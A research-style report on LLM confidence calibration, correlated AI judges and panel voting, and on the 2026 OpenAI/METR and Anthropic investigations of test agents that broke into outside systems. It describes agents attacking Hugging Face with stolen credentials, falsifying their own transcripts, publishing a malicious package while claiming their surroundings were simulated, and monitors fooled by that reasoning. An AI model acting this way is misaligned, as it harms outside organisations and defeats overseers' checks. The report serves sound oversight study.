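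A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ for the same verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which models' token probabilities were well calibrated and their stated confidence was not, and other work that found the reverse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two for a judge picking the better answer in each of 490 pairs. The judge's stated probabilities were off by 0.12 on average. Its token probabilities were off by 0.27, because they were mostly close to 0 or 1. Even so, among pairs where the judge gave the first answer a stated 69% chance on average, that answer won 46% of the time.

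Many commercial models don't give access to token probabilities, so someone running a review often has only stated confidence and reruns to go on. Most studies of stated confidence ask the model for a number, because a number is easy to score. A report written in assured prose with no numbers could be better or worse calibrated than these studies suggest.

### Calibration error and ranking

Stated confidence can be too high or too low, or it can fail to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) shows how much these two failures can differ. A model gave its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, and resolved 9 of them.

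| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

*Expected calibration error* measures the first kind of failure. It is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across the bands, weighted by the size of each band. For this table it is about 0.51, so the model's probabilities were off by about 51 percentage points on average. If those probabilities had been accurate, the model would have resolved about 54 conjectures.

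The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. It would have scored about 0.09 by stating 10% every time.

A third measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect order. Here it was 0.714. The model resolved 6 of the 26 conjectures to which it gave 70% or more, and 3 of the other 61. Its probabilities were useless at face value but would have helped someone choose which conjectures to try first.

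Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated and give no help in deciding which findings to read. This would happen if every finding in the 1,000-unit example came marked "27% sure".

With a set of checked verdicts, someone can learn that "90% sure" verdicts from this kind of session are right about 30% of the time, and relabel the findings to match. But Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale leaves the AUROC unchanged, so any false findings ranked among the real ones will still be there afterwards.

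### Agents judging whether a patch works

The study closest to a review session is Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Three models each wrote patches for 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. For each patch, a second agent running on the same model read the patch, explored the code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. It could not run the tests.

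| Model | Mean estimate after reading the patch | Patches that worked | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC before any patch existed | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The estimates are 34 to 55 points too high, and they hardly separate good patches from bad ones. In a review, the equivalent is a session that confidently approves defective code.

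For all three models, agents that saw only the task description and the original code ranked the outcomes slightly better than agents that saw the finished patch. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. But Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer, and one of their cases fits this. An agent that had not seen the patch gave a browser task a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it could not look up. An agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave the task an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

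*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets its results similarly, suggesting that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to. Neither study isolates this cause.

If that is the problem, asking for faults should help. When Kaddour and colleagues told agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to be right dropped from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix 25%.

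But the gain is smaller than it looks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches about equally. A simple recalibration of the original estimates did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. For the other two models, estimates fell more on the bad patches, as a reader would want, but this difference was also not statistically significant. In a review where most units are sound, an instruction to look for faults also produces more false findings, as Cloudflare found.

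### Agents predicting their own success

Agents are also too optimistic about their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

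In another experiment, models could accept or decline a series of contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. By the scoring argument, a model should accept only if its chance of success is above 50%. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve half of them. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. This suggests that telling sessions the penalty for a mistake has limited value unless they also see how earlier verdicts turned out, and even then only some models adjust.

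It isn't clear whether a session becomes more or less overconfident as it works. In Barkan and colleagues' longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports the reverse for agents on other long tasks. Their mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, against an actual success rate of 31%. Kaddour and colleagues also saw confidence fall when agents watched a programming attempt in progress, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. So a session that starts to sound doubtful late in a review isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong than the others.

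### Searching a crowded folder

Sánchez's experiment is closer to reviewing documents. Six models from six companies answered 41 questions about invented financial records, three times each, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. In the harder version, the folder also contained many irrelevant documents.

In that version, 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%, came with a confidence of 80 or more. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and a provisional correction for this lowers the share to about half. No model abstained, but abstaining offered no scoring advantage.

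The two models that Sánchez describes in most detail behaved differently. In the crowded folder, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to 118 of its 123 answers, and 81% of those 118 were right. The published counts imply that it was this confident about 99% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, close to the invented figures at the start of this section. Claude Fable 5 was this confident about 76% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones, so its confidence was some help in telling them apart.

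### Where confidence helped

Several other results also show that stated confidence is somewhat useful. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asks models to forecast football matches and rate their confidence in each forecast. When the forecasts were grouped by confidence rank within each model, the outcome forecast as most likely occurred 49.8% of the time in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. The ratings seem to reflect that some matches are easier to predict than others.

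ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. But five of the 15 models did worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and says "25%". The worst of them was one of Google's newest at the time, so a recent release date is no guarantee.

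The comparison below applies three of these results to the 67 findings from the 1,000-unit example. It assumes that confidence separates real findings from false ones as well as it separated right answers from wrong ones in the original task.

| Source of the percentages | Right answers with high confidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | Precision among confident findings |
|---|---|---|---|
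| Invented example | 90% | 85% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, crowded folder (90 or more) | 99% | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, crowded folder (90 or more) | 76% | 39% | 42% |
| Open conjectures (70% or more) | 67% | 26% | 49% |

These figures are rough, because the Fable 5 row is based on 23 wrong answers and the last row on 9 resolved conjectures. None of the tasks was a code review. The figures do suggest that confidence is useful for deciding what to check first, at least with some models. But low confidence is a bad reason to skip a finding, because keeping only the confident findings would lose about a quarter of the real ones in the Fable 5 row and a third in the last row.

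How well a session's confidence indicates that its verdict is right has to be measured on the job at hand. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges significantly overstate how often they are right, but the size of the error changes with the task. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections for 13 judges, most of them small models, across eight kinds of task. A correction fitted on one task did harm in 34% of cases when they applied it to another, compared with 9% for one that used 16 labelled examples from the new task. Checking 16 findings takes little work, but in a review with 27% precision only about four of them would be real, so the result would still be uncertain.

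### Confident errors that other judges repeat

Confidence can rank verdicts reasonably well overall and still fail on the errors that matter most. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All of them judged the same 5,003 human-labelled items against written criteria. The items came from nine sets, or panels, and on seven of these most criteria used an ordered scale, such as levels of grammar in an essay.

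The main decision model, Jev, gave a confidence with each verdict, which was somewhat useful for telling wrong verdicts from right ones. On six of the seven ordered panels, errors were more common among its less confident verdicts, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each ordered panel, 84 in all, and checked the verdicts of three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some overlap would happen anyway, because an LLM judge that tends to mark essays down will often match another harsh marker. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each LLM judge gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, which gave an expected rate of 50.3%.

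More expensive models from the same three companies were no more help to a reader, repeating 94.8% of the errors when 52.0% was expected. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, when 47.9% was expected.

Many of these "errors" are open to dispute. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed, and the official label was the rounded average of their ratings. Some of the shared answers may be reasonable readings of the criterion. The human raters also worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the models read a rewritten version, so all the models may have lacked the same rating conventions. Disagreement between raters can't explain the repeats on the other 10 items, but that is a small sample.

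If the pattern holds for code, a second model that confirms a confident finding adds little reassurance, because it would probably have confirmed it even if the finding were wrong. The pattern may be weaker for code, because whether line 88 lets an anonymous user delete an order is a question of fact, while whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 is partly a matter of opinion.

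## Two reviews of AI agent transcripts, and where they went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Working out what the agents had done meant going through far more text than people could read, so other AI agents did most of the reading. In both cases, the people in charge later published a list of what had gone wrong with the review.

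### How three people reviewed 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

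The investigators had two records of the same events. One was a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or about 60 working years.

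The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of this reading, and its sessions often managed large trees of subagents. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and eventually allowed 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each in under seven minutes. The model's safety filters interfered at first, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI provided access without them.

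Much of the work consisted of twelve "sweeps", each of which looked for one kind of behaviour across the whole set:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents at some cost to the agent's own task.
2. For each context window in the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the entries that best showed the behaviour. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
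3. Another session, which METR calls an analysis agent, read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It also looked up parts of the transcripts, and sometimes had a subagent read one in full.
4. This session wrote up how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most striking examples.
5. The investigators read the write-ups and checked what they could.

The design divides the work by both part and concern, and it moved the bottleneck from reading the transcripts to reading the write-ups. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. For three of the twelve sweeps, on joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis. They could also no longer remember some of the sweeps they had run on their first visit. A review with a fixed deadline should probably run only as many sweeps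 as its staff have time to read the results of.

### Errors the analysts made

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched for anything interesting. Many of its claims proved unfounded when checked, but it found some real examples of conflict between agents.

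These are factual errors that someone can find by checking the data. A different problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

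The investigators then had a second analyst review the same episode. It suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, for all the agent knew, the project's owner might have too. This second opinion made the account less accurate. A blind recheck would have prevented the first analyst's view from influencing the second, but both would still have been the same model reading the same excuses.

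The fault in both write-ups was in what the analysts emphasised and left out. The investigators did not catch either analyst in a plain lie, so checking each sentence might have turned up nothing. METR worries that the same tendency affected its whole report, since analysis agents chose and summarised many of the anecdotes. It thinks the report may be too charitable about the agents' deception, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

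The sweeps also missed things. An early sweep for deception did not detect that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. This came to light only because the investigators found examples while following up that sweep. They then added a narrower sweep specifically for tampering, which found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the set. The true number is probably higher, because this sweep missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

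The wording of the question also changed the counts. The sweep found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also covered some other ways of interfering with the scoring. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could miss how much it depends on the definition.

A sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned 10 hits, of which only 3 to 6 were real. This is the problem to expect from the 1,000-unit example when a behaviour is rare. The false hits did little harm, because people can sort 10 hits by hand. But METR also concludes from this sweep that agents very rarely thought about warning anyone. That conclusion depends on how many cases the sweep missed, which nobody measured.

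### Tracing messages to their authors

The best checks in the investigation compared the analysis with something the analysts had not written. The most important one compared the message board with the transcripts. An agent had written every message on the board, so if the set of transcripts was complete, the analysts should be able to pick any message at random and find the point in a transcript where it was written.

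On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in. They sampled 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only 3. OpenAI then searched more carefully and repeated the test on a larger sample.

| Search | Transcripts | Messages checked | Traced to the author |
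|---|---|---|---|
| The investigators' first search | about 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| OpenAI's more detailed search | the same | the same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| OpenAI's larger sample | the same | about 300 about the attack | 25% |
| The investigators' final search | about 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) |

OpenAI estimated that the early set contained roughly 30% of the activity, allowing for authors the search had missed. It then collected a much fuller set with a simpler rule, taking the ExploitGym transcripts from the incident period that mentioned the message board. The investigators returned for a third visit and substantially rewrote their report.

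The fuller set changed what the investigators understood as well as what they could count. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Any number of extra sessions reading the first 285 transcripts might have repeated the mistake, because the missing information was mostly outside those transcripts.

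In the final set, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. METR believes six more came from agents in the set, although the actions that wrote them were missing, often because the transcript had been cut short. (Its appendix table lists seven such messages, which would make 101 in all.) From these counts, METR estimates that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it.

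GPT-5.6 Sol did this search too, but its unreliability matters less here. If it identifies an action as the one that wrote a message, a person can check whether the text matches. If it stops searching too early, the estimate of completeness comes out too low, as happened in the first search of the 15 messages. That error makes the dataset look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better.

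The test can't detect agents that communicated elsewhere, because every sampled message came from the one board. The investigators found some communication through other channels and believe it was a small share, but they base that belief on the sweeps.

### Testing the reconstructed times

To reconstruct the attack, the investigators also needed to know when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Agents' output sometimes included the time, for instance when they ran a command that prints the date. A program collected these times and estimated when the actions in between happened.

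The investigators tested the method by hiding known readings and estimating each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

These results are impressive, but they overstate how accurate the estimates are in general. Known readings tend to come in clusters, so most of the 139,000 cases had another reading close by. The test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without a clock reading, or at the beginning and end of a transcript. Even in the test, the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

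The investigators therefore asked OpenAI to look up the true times of 20 actions, 10 at clock readings and 10 in between, where the times were estimates. The clock readings were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, and METR still warns that some times could be wrong by hours. Such errors hardly affect a graph of messages per hour, but they matter for a claim about which agent did something first.

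Both tests concern facts with one right answer. The investigators had no similar test for judgements such as whether an agent was trying to deceive a human, so there is more reason to trust the chronology and message counts than the descriptions of motive.

### Anthropic's first scan missed an incident

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar, and by the following day it had found three incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left access open, and the model got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs.

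The review gave an exact count but was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

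A figure like 141,006 describes only what the search covered, so it can't show that the review was thorough. Readers also need to know how the reviewers decided which transcripts to search. Anthropic's agents had in effect made that decision wrongly, and nothing in the 141,006 runs could have revealed the mistake. OpenAI's early set of 285 transcripts had the same weakness, which came to light only through a second record, the message board.

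Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The four incidents involved seven runs. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the harmless transcripts it reviewed, people would have to sort through about 920 false positives to find those seven.

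The scan found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But four is very few, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the scan. Claude would never have seen an incident with none of the signs the first stage filtered for.

### A conclusion based on what the model said

In July, Anthropic had also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), because Claude had "believed" that the real systems were part of a simulation. The models had often written this in their reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew the conclusion, writing in September that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now says the models behaved this way because they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on and were reckless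 in pursuing the task.

The change of mind came mostly from experiments on the transcript that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software and 15 outside machines installed it. Researchers showed each tool output the model had received, on its own, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

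The gap is large, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, while the original model did not address the question in 27% of its actions and called the evidence simulated in 72%. The original model had also been told that it had no internet access. That was a reason to think the systems were simulated, but hardly a good enough one after hundreds of signs that they were real.

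A second experiment compared what the model wrote with what it did. Researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the evidence. It stopped using that route only when an outright statement said the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated substitute in 22% of reruns.

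Questioning the model did not settle the matter either. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

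The July report described another of the models, an unreleased research model that stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic saw this as consistent with newer models behaving better, though it warned against reading much into three cases. When researchers later reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5% of the reruns. The original transcript was an accurate record of one run, but that run was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

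LLM graders produced most of these percentages. Anthropic's researchers designed the graders and read outputs that the graders flagged, but could not check everything. They trusted differences between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too harsh or too lenient will be so in both conditions. That is reasonable if the grader makes the same mistakes in both, but it might not if, for example, the reasoning in one condition is more persuasive.

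### Hiding the reasoning from the reviewer

A persuasive transcript misled one of Anthropic's own reviewers. The company's "offline monitor" looks for dangerous behaviour in transcripts after the event. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of instructions, followed by a second filter. Researchers tested it on the three incidents from July, and also tested the check in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks each action before it happens.

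| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | flagged about 1% of actions | would have blocked 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | would have flagged the incident | would have blocked 7% |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the three. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

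METR's investigators saw the same error in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company. In both cases the reviewer read an agent's justification along with its actions and came to accept it. The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, where agents judged patches slightly more accurately before seeing them than after, may be a milder case.

Removing the reasoning does not always improve a review, though. The offline monitor caught the internal research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm it was doing. A reviewer that saw only the actions would have caught Mythos 5 but probably missed the research model.

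It seems best to review important transcripts both with and without the agent's reasoning. If the flag rate jumps from 1% to 50% when the reasoning is removed, reviewers are clearing the transcript mainly because of the agent's explanation, and a person should check whether that explanation is true. This roughly doubles the amount of reviewing, so it may make sense only for transcripts in which an agent did something with serious consequences.

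The figures come from a handful of known incidents, so they measure sensitivity but not specificity. A permitted hacking exercise looks much like an attack, and a monitor that can't see the reasoning may also flag many harmless runs. Anyone copying the method should first test it on transcripts that people have already found harmless.

The same weakness could have affected the scan of 481 million transcripts. If Claude saw the models' reasoning when it reviewed the 9.2 million, it could have missed other incidents because the reasoning contained a good excuse. It is somewhat reassuring that the scan caught the Mythos 5 incident, where the effect was strong.

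### Using an involved model as the analyst

METR defends its method by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, which is hard to dispute. It also says that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, and that it is less sure of these conclusions than it would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

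Critics accept that someone had to use AI, but object to the choice of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query. One critic said this choice might do no harm with current models, but the method would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. Another said that a closely related model is likely to share the outlook of the agents it reviews, whether or not it is trying to protect them.

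METR acknowledges much of this. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident they would have noticed any. They add that reading transcripts full of cooperation between agents might have made an analyst more inclined to collude.

The critics seem right that the time pressure justifies using AI but not relying on a single model that was itself involved. At $300 a transcript, repeating the whole analysis on 100 transcripts with another company's model would have cost around $30,000, a small part of the total. This would guard against a model that protects its own kind, but it would do less about mistakes that all models tend to make. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study often repeated one another's errors, and Anthropic's monitor also easily accepted an agent's excuses.

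The same objection applies to Anthropic, which used Claude to search for misconduct by Claude and to grade many of the experiments that followed. The obvious remedy is a second review by outsiders. Something like this happened after a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute (AISI, 2026) and Anthropic (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026) analysed the incident independently and published their findings on the same day in October.

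Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR about the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information. Its first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December 2026, METR had not published the results. It had published two other pieces on Anthropic, but neither investigates the incidents. The first was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The second was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own document. They call their review "relatively lightweight".

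## Combining verdicts when sessions agree or disagree

When several sessions judge the same unit, the orchestrator must combine their verdicts. It can count votes, keep every defect any session reported, or find out why the sessions disagree. The right choice depends on how often the sessions make the same mistakes and how likely a single session is to notice a real defect.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

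The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for voting in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury answers a yes-or-no question and has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50% and the jurors err independently, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. For sessions that are each right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%.

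If *p* is below 50%, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. A session can be right about most units and still have less than a 50% chance of noticing a particular bug, in which case adding sessions makes the majority more likely to miss it.

Independence is harder to achieve. It means that, for a unit with a given true answer, one session's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Sessions that never communicate can still fail this condition, because they may share training data or instructions, or lack the same file. If nine sessions always return the same verdict, their nine votes contain no more information than one.

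### The effective number of votes

Most panels are somewhere between these extremes, and a short calculation shows where. Score each judge 1 for a wrong verdict on a unit and 0 for a right one. Suppose these scores have variance σ² for every judge and correlation φ between any two judges. The share of wrong votes in a panel of *k* judges is the average of the scores, and its variance is

$$\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\phi\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\phi\bigr]$$

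For *n* independent judges the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be just as steady:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

This is the *effective number of votes*. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in the 1960s for surveys that interview people in clusters. When φ is 0, the effective number is *k*, and when φ is 1, it is 1. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/φ.

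| Judges | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

The effective number doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often each judge is right. Some of the correlation comes from difficulty, since a hard unit will mislead many judges even if they have nothing else in common.

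### Nine judges worth about two votes

The last column uses a correlation measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the main test, 100 people had already judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

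The majority of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Removing any one of six of the judges would have raised the panel's accuracy. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same error rates for each answer and level of difficulty but erred independently, and its majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

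All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was a useful sign, but one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the nine judges had been independent.

Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduced how correlated they were. Two models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

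More sophisticated ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. A standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without the correct answers, scored 70.7%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. On three of the four, the best single judge beat every method by one to seven points, though identifying that judge also requires correct answers.

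Some of these "errors" are reasonable readings that most people didn't share, but such readings can't be the main explanation, because the judges still shared many errors where the right answer was clearer. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed right answers. More serious limits are that the nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and that Kohli didn't test code review.

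There is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The confident errors that LLM judges repeated in Rao and Callison-Burch's study fit the same pattern.

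The votes alone can't reveal this problem. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts would accept 120 of the 200. *Multi-Agent Screening* proves that, without the experts' decisions, the same pattern of nominations fits a precision of 0% or 100% as well as the true 60%, unless the reviewers err independently. Measuring the correlation requires units with known answers. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 such units.

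### Panels that review papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models on a task closer to a real review. Up to eight LLM reviewers from different model families assessed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences, and the study compared their reviews with those of the human reviewers.

Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. This range isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 2.18 independent votes, because human reviewers also share some mistakes with one another. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

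The study also took the models through the later stages of a conference, where authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine models acted as area chair. After reading AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% after reading human reviews.

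Mueller tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None of them both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

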